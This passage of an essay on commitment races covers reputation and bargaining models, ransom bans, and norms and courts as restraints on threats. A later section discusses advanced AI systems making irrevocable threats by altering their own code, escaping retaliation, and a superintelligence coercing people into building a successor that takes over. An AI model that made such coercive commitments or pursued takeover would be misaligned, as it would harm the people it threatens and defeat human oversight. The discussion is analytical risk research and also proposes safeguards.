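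In *Models of reputation-based cooperation*, Lie-Panis (2023) explains revenge in a similar way. In one of the models, an actor meets a series of partners who can each harm her, and punishing them lowers her own payoff. Cooperation is possible only if punishing one partner makes later partners less likely to transgress. For the same reason, an apology must lower the offender's payoff if he profited from the offence, but it doesn't have to if he didn't. The model also implies that punishment should depend on what everyone knows. If Ann lets an insulting offer pass because she privately knows it was a mistake, later proposers will see only that she gave in.

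### The chain-store paradox

This hope is harder to justify if everyone knows when the encounters will end. The last proposer knows that refusing a low offer can't win Ann better offers later, so he offers 1 dollar and she takes it. The same reasoning then applies to the proposer before him, and so on back to the first, as in the centipede game.

Economists call this the chain-store paradox, after an example Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A chain has shops in many towns, and in each town a local rival decides whether to open. If he does, the chain can share the market or fight a price war. Suppose the chain gets 2 if the rival stays out, 0 if it shares and −1 if it fights. The rival gets 0 if he stays out, 1 if the chain shares and −1 if it fights. If the players reason backwards from the last town, every rival opens and the chain never fights. But Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks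 what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the chain has fought the first hundred, contradicting that prediction each time.

In 1982, David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts resolved the paradox by assuming that the rivals are slightly unsure what kind of manager the chain has. Suppose they think there is a 1 percent chance that the manager is stubborn and will always fight. If ordinary managers never fought, rivals who saw one price war would conclude that this manager was stubborn, and every later rival would stay out. An ordinary manager would therefore want to fight too.

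With the payoffs above, the last rival stays out if he thinks the manager is more than 50 percent likely to be stubborn. For the rival before him, 25 percent is enough, because an ordinary manager may also fight to seem stubborn to the last rival. The threshold halves with each earlier town, so a 1 percent chance deters any rival with at least six others after him. Out of 1,000 rivals, the first 994 stay out, although the manager is almost certainly bluffing. Reputation here helps the party making the threat, because it deters rivals as a binding contract to fight would.

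The result depends on what kind of stubbornness the rivals think is possible. A small chance that the manager always shares the market would change nothing. Wolitzky also describes a 1986 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, which shows that small doubts can support a wide range of outcomes if the stubborn types are chosen suitably.

### At most six clashes

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, removed much of this dependence. They studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows all her past actions. The opponents may suspect her of being any of many stubborn types, as long as they give some probability to the type that always takes the action she would most like to commit to. If she is also patient enough, her average payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at least close to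 what she would get by committing.

In Chicken, a driver would most like to commit to going Straight. Suppose she goes Straight every time, and each newcomer starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that she always does.

1. A newcomer resists, by going Straight himself, only if he thinks the chance that she will go Straight is at most one half.
2. A driver who always goes Straight was certain to do what she then does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is such a driver therefore at least doubles each time someone resists.
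3. Six doublings raise the probability from 1 percent to 64 percent. A seventh would raise it above 100 percent, which is impossible.

She therefore meets resistance at most six times, and all the other newcomers Swerve. If the newcomers had started out believing there was a one in a million chance that she was stubborn, she would meet resistance at most 19 times. She only has to convince the newcomers that she will go Straight this time, not prove that she is stubborn.

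The value of this to her depends on her patience. Let *δ* be the weight she gives to each game relative to the one before it. In the worst case, the six crashes come first and she gets 0 in each, then 3 in every later game. By the formula in *Reputation* (Manea 2016), she is sure of an average of at least 3*δ*⁶. This is 2.82 if *δ* is 0.99 and 1.59 if *δ* is 0.9, only slightly more than the 1.5 that each driver expects in the mixed equilibrium. If *δ* is 0.8, she is sure of only 0.79, and building the reputation may not be worthwhile.

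Reputation can reward the unfair demands it was supposed to prevent, because a patient player can use hers to make such demands as well as to resist them. In the 10-dollar game, a long-lived player who can name only whole dollars would rather be known for demanding 9 than for demanding 5. A newcomer who plays only once gains nothing by resisting her, because he has no later games in which to benefit.

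Levine and Fudenberg note that the result needs changing for games in which players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may never see how the player building a reputation would have acted in situations that didn't arise. For example, a seller who would always deliver good quality can't show it if nobody buys from her.

### Reputations that fade

Others may also see a player's actions imperfectly. Wolitzky explains a 2004 theorem by Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson about this case. Suppose a seller has become known for good quality, but even careful work occasionally produces a bad item. Her customers will blame one bad item on bad luck, so she can be careless now and then. She does this repeatedly, and eventually her customers realise that she is an ordinary seller. She may have earned nearly as much as a committed seller before then, because a player with any given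 degree of patience cares mostly about the earlier periods.

The theorem applies only when a player would gain by departing from the action she is known for. A driver known for going Straight would not gain by Swerving, since Straight is her best response once the others Swerve. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a reputation for bullying to fade in Chicken, though a reputation for honest dealing is at risk.

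Some features of real life can sustain reputations. If there is a small chance in each period that a new owner takes over the shop, customers never become certain whom they are dealing with. Customers may also remember only recent sales. In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, this short memory produces a cycle in which the seller exploits her customers whenever her recent record is clean, and then slowly regains their trust.

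### Games that can end for good

A reputation takes time to build, and a serious conflict may end the game first. If each crash had an even chance of ending a driver's career, she would have a 1 in 64 chance of still driving after six. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2024) studies games like this, in which the players' actions affect whether there will be another round. In them, even a patient player whose actions everyone can see may gain nothing from her reputation.

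In Luo's version of the chain-store game, a chain that lets a rival in may lose its position altogether. If the chain is sufficiently more likely to survive by fighting than by sharing, there is an equilibrium in which it always fights and the rivals stay out. This is the only equilibrium in which rivals with the same beliefs about the manager always act the same way. If rivals with the same beliefs can act differently, there are also equilibria in which the chain gets almost nothing, provided it is unlikely to survive a rival's entry whether it fights or shares. In these equilibria, the chain would be rewarded later for revealing now that it is ordinary, but it will probably not survive long enough to receive the reward.

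Luo also considers a government that wants to deter revolts by punishing rebels. Its strength is the share of the population whose attack it could withstand. Suppose a punished rebel loses three times what he would gain from a successful revolt, and that the government's strength varies little and people can judge it accurately. Then a small difference in average strength can decide whether the government survives. It deters most revolts and lasts if its average strength is above one quarter, but almost certainly falls in the first period if it is below.

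High stakes limit what reputation can do in a commitment race. An agent that expects only a few conflicts, any of which could destroy it, can't count on having time to become known either as a bully or for resisting bullies.

### When the opponent also has a reputation

An opponent who will play again has more reason to resist than a newcomer who plays once. He may also hesitate to yield for fear that the other player will then treat him even worse. Wolitzky points out that a player can show that she will keep taking an action while her opponent resists, but not that she will continue once he yields.

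In Chicken he has no reason to fear this, because she can do nothing worse to him than go Straight. According to a 1993 result by Klaus Schmidt, a player in such a game can still secure nearly her commitment payoff if she is much more patient than her opponent. If they are equally patient, she may not be willing to crash as many times as it would take to convince him.

Reputation can fail between equally patient players even when they want the same thing. Suppose each gets 1 if both choose an action B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Cripps and Jonathan Thomas proved in 1997 that if the players are patient and the chance of commitment is small enough, there are equilibria in which both get almost nothing, even though each could keep choosing B to try to get the other to follow.

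### A war of attrition

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) apply these ideas to bargaining. Two parties divide a sum of money, and each has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning it will never accept less than a fixed demand. An ordinary party can pretend to be stubborn. If the demands are incompatible, each party holds out and hopes the other will give in first.

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 10 dollars and both demand 6. They discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a year, so a dollar loses about a tenth of its value to them with each year of delay. The rate at which each gives in follows from what would make the other willing to wait:

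1. If Ann gives in now, she gets the 4 dollars that Ben's demand leaves her. Waiting costs her the interest on this, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 dollars a year.
2. If Ben gives in first, she gets 6 dollars instead of 4 and so gains 2.
3. If Ben gives in at a rate of *λ* a year, waiting brings her an expected gain of 2*λ* a year.
4. She is indifferent between waiting and giving in when 2*λ* = 0.40, so *λ* = 0.2.

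Ann and Ben each give in at a rate of 0.2 per year. If Ben's rate were higher, Ann would wait, and if it were lower, she would give in at once. The same is true with their roles reversed. The chance that a given party gives in during the first year is about 18 percent. Their combined rate is 0.4 per year, so an agreement takes two and a half years on average.

By then the money is worth less to them. Ann and Ben are each always indifferent between waiting and giving in, so each expects a payoff of 4 dollars, the amount they could have had at the start. Together they expect 8 dollars, so the delay costs them a fifth of the total. More patience wouldn't help, because if they discounted the future at half the rate, they would hold out for twice as long and lose the same amount. If both demanded 9 dollars, each would expect only 1 dollar, and an agreement would take 40 years on average.

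Each party's reputation for stubbornness grows while it holds out. If each had a 1 percent chance of being stubborn at the start and both were still holding out after about 23 years, each would be certain that the other was stubborn, and they would never agree. This happens only if both are stubborn, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so nearly all of the loss comes from delay.

Ann and Ben can't easily escape by splitting the difference. If Ann offers to take 5 dollars, she reveals that she isn't stubborn, while Ben still might be. Even if Ben isn't stubborn, he can then keep insisting on 6, knowing that she will soon give in. So when they can make offers frequently, Ann gets about as much by changing her demand as by accepting his. Levin (2006) observes in *Bargaining and Reputation* that revealing oneself to be rational basically means admitting defeat.

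### Why modest demands can win

The parties are often not so evenly matched. In general, with demands as shares of the total, Ben gives in at the rate

*λ*(Ben) = *r*(Ann) × (1 − *a*(Ben)) / (*a*(Ann) + *a*(Ben) − 1),

where *r*(Ann) is Ann's discount rate and *a*(Ann) and *a*(Ben) are the two demands. A greedy demand leaves the other side little to lose by waiting, so the greedy party has to give in only slowly to keep the other side indifferent. But a party that seldom gives in gains little credit for holding out, because an ordinary party would probably have held out too. Its reputation therefore grows slowly. The party whose reputation would take longer to reach certainty has to make up the difference by sometimes giving in at the very start.

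For example, if Ben demands 8 dollars and Ann demands 6, his rate is 0.05 and hers is 0.1. The table compares this case with others in which both discount the future at a rate of 0.1. It shows the payoffs, in dollars, for an ordinary Ann and an ordinary Ben.

| Demands (Ann, Ben) | Chance of being stubborn (Ann, Ben) | Ben gives in at once | Expected payoffs (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 1%, 1% | never | 4.00, 4.00 |
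| 6, 8 | 1%, 1% | 90% of the time | 5.60, 4.00 |
| 6, 6 | 10%, 1% | 90% of the time | 5.80, 4.00 |
| 6, 6 | 10%, 10% | never | 4.00, 4.00 |

Ben gains nothing by demanding 8 instead of 6, and he gives Ann an advantage. That advantage becomes decisive when stubbornness is rarer. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stubborn, Ben would give in at once 99 percent of the time.

Abreu and Gul show that when stubborn people are very rare but might make almost any demand, the parties agree with little delay. Their shares then depend on their patience. Two equally patient parties split the money about equally, and a party whose discount rate is half the other's gets about two thirds. Even if only a few stubborn demands are possible, delay disappears except in special cases. The loss of a fifth arises in one of these cases, because Ann and Ben are equally patient and neither can imitate a stubborn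 person who demands less than 6.

Reputation can therefore discourage the extreme demands that make commitment races dangerous. But these results assume that the parties know each other's discount rates and chances of being stubborn, that these chances become small at about the same rate, and that everyone expects the same equilibrium. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky 2024) summarises Wolitzky's earlier work on what a party can guarantee itself if it assumes only that the other side will respond sensibly. A party with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stubborn can guarantee itself about 13 percent of the total by making a demand that rises over time to compensate it for the delay.

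### A race to seem stubborn

The last two rows of the table show how a race can restart before bargaining begins. If Ann raises her chance of being stubborn from 1 to 10 percent, her expected payoff rises from 4 to 5.80 dollars. If Ben then does the same, each expects 4 dollars again, but their chance of never agreeing has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Abreu and Gul take these chances as given. If the parties could influence them in advance, each would want to look more stubborn than the other, unless looking stubborn cost too much or third parties penalised it.

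Lie-Panis describes how displays of commitment can escalate. People may make a demanding display, such as undergoing a group's initiation rite, and also express outrage at those who don't. If people who haven't made the display would lose too much by expressing outrage, a wider audience can infer that anyone who expresses it has made the display. The outrage also gives everyone else more reason to take part. Eventually the whole group may make the same display, which then no longer distinguishes anyone, and the display can keep getting more demanding.

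Political leaders also make commitments in front of an audience. A leader who backs down from a public threat may lose support at home, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. The risk of this penalty makes the threat more credible, much as stirring up their members helped Schelling's union officials. But it also makes retreat harder, and if the other side has made a public threat too, both leaders could be locked in, as in Crawford's model.

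### What bargainers do in practice

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model in laboratory experiments by introducing stubborn bargainers. The other participants imitated them, as the theory predicts. The researchers also found signs that some people did the opposite and opened with demands that gave way to the stubborn bargainers. The experiments therefore support the model's central mechanism, that a few stubborn bargainers give ordinary ones a reason to act tough. Embrey and colleagues describe the agreement with the theory as qualitative, so the results are weaker support for precise predictions such as the loss of a fifth.

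Evidence from outside the laboratory fits less well. Wolitzky reports that in studies of union contracts, strikes seem to be more common and to last longer when the two sides are less certain about each other, as theories of bargaining under uncertainty predict. But one side rarely gives in completely, which is how a war of attrition would end, and compromise is more common than such models predict. More recent studies, including some of detailed records of eBay offers, also find substantial delay. Compromise and failure to agree are both more common than the models predict, and people often offer to split the difference.

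These compromises suggest that real bargainers can often lower a demand without losing everything they were holding out for. If so, protecting a reputation should cause less delay than it does between Ann and Ben. The failed negotiations are harder to interpret, because some pairs of buyers and sellers may have had no price they could both accept.

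## What happens when norms and laws decide which commitments count?

A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that game theory predicts human behavior poorly because every game is part of a larger one, in which reputation and collusion often decide the result. In the reader's example, an AI system playing Chicken throws away its steering wheel but has a friend waiting to jump in with a new one at the last minute. Someone who read only the system's code would not know about the friend.

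The commitment can fail even if the other driver only suspects that she has a friend who will replace the wheel. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *h* that she has such a friend, who will act only if he doesn't Swerve. If he goes Straight, he gets 3 with the friend and 0 without, or 3*h* on average. If he Swerves, he gets 1. So he goes Straight if *h* is above one third, and they crash if she has no such friend.

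Outsiders can also make a commitment stronger. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party to take his bet, and the union officials needed members who would be angry if they conceded. Whether outsiders encourage or discourage a commitment race depends on what they reward and punish.

### Two kinds of fine

Suppose a driver announces that she will go Straight, and her community fines anyone who says this and then Swerves. As with Schelling's penalties, a fine of more than 1 makes her threat credible. The other driver Swerves, so the driver who made the announcement gets 3, which is 1.5 more than she could expect in the ordinary game. The audience costs that political leaders face work like this fine.

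The community could instead fine the announcement itself. If the fine is more than 1.5, even a successful threat leaves her with less than the 1.5 she could expect without it, so she has no reason to threaten anyone. If the community catches only half of all threats, the fine has to be more than 3.

A community may fine people both for making threats and for backing down from them. Suppose the fine for backing down is large enough to make every threat binding, and the fine for making a threat is *g*. In the symmetric equilibrium of the model of Chicken with a commitment stage, each driver then threatens with probability (1.5 − *g*)/2.5.

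| Fine for threatening | How often each driver threatens | How often they crash | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | never | 25% | 1.5 |

Crashes are rarest with a fine of 1, because an occasional threat by one driver settles who will yield. The drivers do better with a fine of 1.5, because they never pay it. If the community gave the money back to the drivers as a group, a fine of 1 would be best, with a payoff of 1.6 for each driver.

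Fining the dangerous act would work better than either. With a fine of more than 1 for going Straight, both drivers always Swerve and get 2 each. The fine has to be larger if other people punish Swerving. For example, if a driver's friends shame her for backing down, and she minds this as much as a fine of 2, the fine for going Straight has to be more than 3 to guarantee that she Swerves. European governments had this problem when they punished duelling, because polite society punished men who refused to fight.

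### Which commitments do courts enforce?

Legal systems strengthen some commitments and weaken others. Courts make promises in ordinary contracts credible by penalising people who break them. Criminal law punishes extortion, which roughly means demanding something under threat of unlawful harm. The threat itself is usually a crime even if the victim refuses and the extortionist then does nothing.

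The law doesn't punish every threat in Schelling's strict sense. Workers who threaten to strike may hope they never have to, and so may workers who threaten to burn down the factory, but the strike threat is usually lawful because workers have a right to stop working. The law thus supplies a standard, which the ultimatum game lacks, for telling threats from fair refusals. That standard isn't always simple, since in many places it is a crime to demand money for keeping a true secret, even where anyone may lawfully reveal it.

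A second set of rules makes threats less profitable. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a contract signed under duress is voidable, which means the victim can cancel it. If Ben forces Ann to sign away 9 of their 10 dollars, he gains nothing once she goes to court, though he can still profit if he makes her hand over cash and then disappears.

Duress rules can also hurt the person they are meant to protect. Schelling's kidnapper would have freed his prisoner if the prisoner could have made a binding promise to stay silent. A court that enforced such promises might save this prisoner, but it would also make kidnapping safer for future kidnappers. Refusing to enforce them makes sense as a policy chosen before anyone knows who the victims will be, which is how an updateless agent would choose.

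Courts also limit the penalties that people can write into their own contracts. Common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in the contract, and judges in many other countries can reduce it. Schelling's house buyer agreed to forfeit 5,000 dollars to a third party if he paid more than a set price for the house, even though the third party would lose nothing if he did. A court might well refuse to enforce that penalty, and a seller who knew this could ignore it. This makes it harder to commit through a contract like the buyer's, although people can still get around the courts, for example by locking the money in a smart contract.

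### Do ransom bans reduce kidnapping?

Duress rules do little to deter an extortionist who takes cash, so some governments have tried to stop victims from paying. Ransom bans penalise giving in to the threat, in the hope that people won't kidnap if they don't expect to be paid.

Suppose a kidnapping costs the kidnappers 30 in effort and risk, and the ransom is 100. Kidnapping is profitable if more than 30 percent of families pay. A ban that reduces the share from 90 to 50 percent lowers the kidnappers' average profit from 60 to 20, so they continue, and more captives have nobody to pay for them. The ban prevents kidnappings only if it brings the share below 30 percent. The ban may also reduce the kidnappers' risk, because families who intend to pay secretly have a reason to avoid the police. If that lowers the cost of a kidnapping to 20, the share who pay has to fall below 20 percent.

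A fine is unlikely to deter parents who would give everything they own for their child, so in March 1991 Italy passed a law that let the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and the immediate family. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. The number fell from 511 between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, to 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. After that, kidnapping largely died out.

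Most of the fall therefore came before the law. The law may still have helped to end the remaining kidnappings, but so may the gangs' move into the drug trade, which was less risky and paid better. Barbieri and Mete treat both as only partial explanations, and put more weight on electoral pressure and the conduct of the security forces.

One of their cases shows how hard it is for a state to commit to refusing ransom demands. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in northern Italy in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire, later reduced to one billion. His family paid in August, but the kidnappers called the money a first instalment and kept him. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the 1991 law didn't yet exist, and planned an ambush with one police force. Officers from another force advised paying the second instalment. Casella's mother appeared in chains in a Calabrian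 town square, and the government came under intense pressure to save him. The ambush led to one kidnapper's capture, and Casella escaped about a month later, after two years in captivity.

A government that refuses to bargain must be willing to lose a captive whose face is on television every night, and all its agencies must follow the same policy. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the political value of the victims' lives and the weakness of the government gave the last kidnappers a good deal of power.

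Harsher penalties for kidnappers may also have led some to kill their captives. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. They found that deaths became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, and that the trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for murder. To see why, suppose murder carries 30 years in prison, and killing the captive reduces a kidnapper's chance of conviction from 40 to 30 percent. A kidnapper who kills would then serve 9 years on average. If kidnapping carries 15 years, he would serve an average of 6 years if he released the captive, so he has a reason to do so. If kidnapping carries 25 years, that average rises to 10, and he would serve less time by killing.

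Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the death rate over time apart from a brief spike in 1989. This finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong, because their records include only 79 deaths in 654 kidnappings and a few cases could change the rate a lot in any one year.

Colombia tried a broader approach. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993), a national statute against kidnapping, penalised people who helped to arrange ransoms, including company officials who paid or concealed them. However, Colombian law came to allow payments made to protect the captive's life and safety. Almost any family could claim that motive, so kidnappers had little reason to think the ban would stop families from paying.

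Governments also undermine each other. In May 2020, Italian intelligence officers helped free an Italian aid worker in Somalia. *Release of Italian aid worker shines spotlight on European divisions over ransoms* (2020), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes how European governments differ over paying. Suppose half of potential captives come from countries that pay 90 percent of the time and half from countries that never pay. Kidnappers who can't tell them apart will get a ransom 45 percent of the time, which in the example above is enough for them to keep kidnapping. The countries that refuse then lose captives without deterring anyone. If kidnappers can tell them apart, refusing protects a country's own citizens, and kidnappers concentrate on people from countries that pay.

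The case for ransom bans therefore rests more on the model than on the Italian record. A ban works only if nearly everyone, including governments, obeys it when obeying is hardest.

### Who punishes when there is no court?

Many communities enforce promises without courts. The economist Michihiro Kandori (1992) studied how this can work when people keep changing partners and so can't punish the person who cheated them. In one version of his model, people know nothing about a new partner's past, but anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too. Cheating then spreads through the community until it reaches the person who started it. Fear of this can keep everyone honest, but a single mistake can destroy cooperation for everybody.

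Labels work better. Suppose people play the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, in which each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6. Anyone who defects against a partner in good standing carries a bad label in the next round, and her next partner is free to defect against her. She gains 1 now but loses 4 in the next round, when she gets 1 instead of 5. So she should cooperate if she gives the next round at least a quarter of the weight she gives this one. Kandori showed that labels of this kind can support any outcome that is better for everyone than mutual punishment, as long as people are patient and the labels are accurate.

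In this example, a player who punishes a cheat loses nothing, because defecting is the better reply anyway. In Chicken, someone who resists a bully may crash, so although everyone would like bullies to be resisted, each driver would prefer that somebody else do it.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986) simulated this problem. In his model, a player who breaks a norm gains 3 and hurts everyone else a little. Anyone who sees the offence can punish the player, in which case the offender loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Players copied those who did well, and the willingness to punish tended to decline because punishers took a loss that others avoided. Axelrod then let players punish anyone who had seen an offence and done nothing, with the same losses for each side. Under this rule, overlooking an offence saves a player 2 but risks a loss of 9, so punishing is better if the chance of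 being caught is above 2 in 9. The norm became established in all of his runs with this rule.

In 2005, José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's model and found that they could get the opposite result by running it for longer or slightly changing its parameters. Punishing those who fail to punish can sustain a norm, but Axelrod's simulations don't show that it usually will.

Another difficulty is that punishment sustains bad norms as well as good ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) analysed groups whose members follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and punish anyone who fails to punish. If being punished is worse than obeying, nobody gains by disobeying, whatever the rule requires. The rule could be to share food, wear a particular hat or avenge every insult.

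In commitment races, "never threaten anyone" and "always carry out your threats" can both be stable rules. A community that punishes only backing down has more crashes and lower payoffs than one that severely punishes threats, but no member can improve matters by being the only one to ignore the rule. The first community might do worse in competition with the second, or eventually copy its rule, but this could take a long time.

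Norms about commitments vary. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a board game in which a friend of Kokotajlo's committed to making him lose if he made a certain move. Players in their circle considered this normal and fun, but Kokotajlo suspected that most people would call it unsportsmanlike or even bullying. In the discussion of the post, he also mentioned cultures in which anyone could swear an oath and would lose a lot of status by breaking it. He suggested studying how ideas of fairness worked in the past, especially when people from different cultures met. This history could provide evidence about which norms prevent conflict, which can't be learned from a theorem that allows almost any norm.

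### Paying the victim

Punishment would be easier to sustain if it benefited whoever imposed it. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, simulated agreements with this property. Their players meet only once, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. There are four types of player:

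- Proposers pay 0.05 to ask their partner to promise to cooperate. They cooperate if the partner agrees and otherwise refuse to play.
- Plain cooperators accept such proposals but never make them.
- Open defectors decline to promise and always defect.
- False promisers agree and then defect.

Anyone who breaks a promise pays the other player 4. A false promiser who meets a proposer ends up with −2 and the proposer with 2.95, which is more than the proposer would get with an honest partner. Open defectors get nothing from proposers, who won't play with them. In a population of 100 players who tended to copy the more successful, all the players were proposers 77 percent of the time and all were open defectors 19 percent of the time. By Han and colleagues' formulas, proposers have the advantage over both kinds of defector with these payoffs if a proposal costs less than 0.4 and the compensation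 is more than about 1.04.

Compensation solves one of Axelrod's problems, because the injured player wants to collect it. But the model assumes that promise-breakers pay, and someone has to make them. The game also has only one outcome worth promising, so the players never have to negotiate what to promise.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) removed this second simplification. In its model, two firms each choose between a better and a worse technology. If they choose different ones, the firm with the better technology earns 5 and the other earns 1. If both choose the better one, each earns 6*α* − 1, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and is lower when competition is fiercer. When *α* is below one third, each firm wants the better technology only if the other doesn't take it, much as each driver in Chicken wants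 to go Straight only if the other Swerves.

Either firm can pay 0.1 to propose that they choose different technologies and that the one that earns more compensate the other. If the compensation makes their earnings equal, each gets 2.95 after the cost of the proposal. If they instead both choose the better technology without an agreement, each gets 0.20 when *α* is 0.2 and 3.20 when *α* is 0.7. The agreement is therefore worth making only if *α* is below about 0.66. In the simulations, firms that proposed agreements were common below that level. Above it, the option of making agreements could reduce average earnings, at least when firms had only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies.

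A version with five firms gave a similar result. Agreements helped when the market had room for only two firms with the better technology, but not when all five could use it without competing. In both versions, agreements are worth their cost only when the parties would otherwise compete with each other.

The terms of compensation also affected who did well. Some proposers claimed the better technology and offered to pay, while others accepted the worse one and asked for payment. The first group did better than the second if the standard payments were too low to equalise earnings, and worse if they were too high. An enforceable agreement can prevent a clash, but the parties still have a reason to fight over its terms.

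### Does the race move to the rules?

A similar dispute could arise over laws. Suppose a water authority decides which of the two farms' standards of fairness to apply. The choice is worth 1.67 units a year to either farm, or 50 units if the rule lasts for 30 years. Each farm therefore has a reason to lobby the authority early and hard, arguing that its own standard is the natural one.

This contest is less dangerous than the original one as long as the authority always reaches a decision. Even if the small farm loses, it gets 3.33 units, whereas it would get nothing if both farms held out for their own standard. The authority can also revise a bad rule later, which the farms couldn't do if they had bound themselves permanently. But if two authorities claim the same river and adopt different standards, the farms may end up with no water again. For the same reason, the boomerang protocol depends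 on everyone accepting one record of commitments.

A new law that bans a kind of commitment but spares existing ones can also start a race, because agents will hurry to commit before it takes effect. If the law cancels existing commitments too, nobody gains by hurrying, but people may trust honest contracts less because a later law could cancel those as well.

The authority may also use its power to make its own threats. In a discussion with Dai, Kokotajlo thought that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries. He explained that governments suppress it and run a "much more benign version" themselves, in which people who don't pay taxes or obey the law go to jail.

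Dai had imagined a top tier of superintelligent AI systems that cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. Kokotajlo compared this to a capable elite ruling over the masses, which he thought was typically not that bad. Dai answered that present-day rulers can't take everything because they need their subjects alive to work, must avoid making them unhappy enough to rebel, and have to spend resources watching for rebellion and putting it down. A superintelligence, Dai said, could avoid these limits by demanding that its victims build an AI system that shares its goals and let that system take over.

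Kokotajlo agreed there were important differences and said he was keen to study them. Dai's reply seriously weakens the comparison with taxes. A tax collector who returns every year has a reason to leave people enough to live on, while a kidnapper who will never see the family again does not. An authority that could replace its subjects would be more like the kidnapper.

### Could AI systems escape these restraints?

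If threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, one might expect the same of advanced AI systems. *The Commitment Races problem* gives five reasons for doubt:

1. AI systems could make devastating commitments simply by altering their code. People can seldom bind themselves to lifelong revenge just by deciding to.
2. AI systems could also make their commitments credible more easily, especially to agents that predict them in detail.
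3. Some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than human ones, so they have less to fear from making threats.
4. Reputation may restrain them less. Their threats could be more devastating, and they may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who will bully them if they show weakness.
5. Brutal threats and costly fights still happen among people, especially where there is no government. AI systems should do better than people in this respect, not just as well.

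The first two reasons mean that an AI system might not need a community to fine it for backing down, because it could make backing down impossible. The third means that a community might be unable to collect a fine for threatening. In the Chicken example, the fine would have to be more than 15 to deter a system that expects to pay it only one time in ten. The fourth reason concerns informal penalties, and the fifth concerns what we should aim for.

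If a victim can verify a commitment by reading an AI system's code, an inspector may be able to find it the same way, perhaps before the system uses it. This would make threats easier to detect than they are among people. Inspection would not help with agents that bargain only by predicting each other from far away, since no inspector or court could reach them.

Kokotajlo's forecast was less gloomy than his list. If AI systems took over the world and were only as good at these things as people are, he thought they would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up norms and a stable government. He still considered the risk unacceptably high. His forecast depends on enough participants surviving the early fights to form a government.

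People could build some of the necessary institutions in advance. Researchers who reviewed the risks of multi-agent AI in 2025 suggested giving each AI agent a unique identifier, so that others could look up its record and it couldn't escape a bad reputation by changing its name. An agent could still try to become known for carrying out threats even when doing so harms itself, but it would have to accept that harm and avoid punishment afterwards. The researchers expected this to often be a poor strategy, which makes reputation more useful for cooperation than for coercion. Courts would also need to decide who is liable when an AI agent breaks a contract or causes harm, and the law on this is still undeveloped.

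The same researchers proposed limits on what kinds of commitments AI systems may make and where they may make them. The obvious limit is to require human approval, but a threat may be credible only because no human can stop it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure a nuclear launch even if its leaders were dead or unable to act. The system's ability to work without them made it valuable as a deterrent, but also made an accident so dangerous. A country that keeps humans in control of such decisions loses some credibility if its rivals don't do the same, so each has a reason to wait for the others to go first.

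## If others enforce promises, what is left for commitment-based reasoning?

Someone might keep a promise because she would earlier have wanted to bind herself to it, or because others would punish her for breaking it. Suppose breaking a promise would gain her *g*, and others would catch her with probability *d* and then impose a penalty *F*. A plain best-responder keeps the promise whenever *d* × *F* is more than *g*, even without the first reason. According to the redundancy argument, nobody therefore needs commitment-based reasoning where enforcement is good enough.

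In a thought experiment of Parfit's, Ann's car has broken down in the desert, and she will die unless someone rescues her. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. In *Precommitments*, an online essay on how promises help people cooperate, the driver is an expert at reading faces. If Ann is a best-responder, she will have no reason to pay once she is safe, so he sees that her promise is a lie and drives off. If she always keeps her word, he sees that too and rescues her.

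Now suppose the driver can't read faces but can go to court. If he wins, Ann has to pay the 1,000 dollars plus 500 in costs.

- If he would win 80 percent of the time, breaking her promise would cost her 1,200 dollars on average. She pays, so he can safely rescue her.
- If he would win half the time, breaking it would cost her only 750 dollars. She keeps the money, and a driver who foresees this leaves her in the desert.

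Above the two-thirds threshold, the driver doesn't need to know how Ann reasons, but below it, Ann is saved only if she is disposed to keep promises and the driver can detect that disposition.

### Where penalties run out

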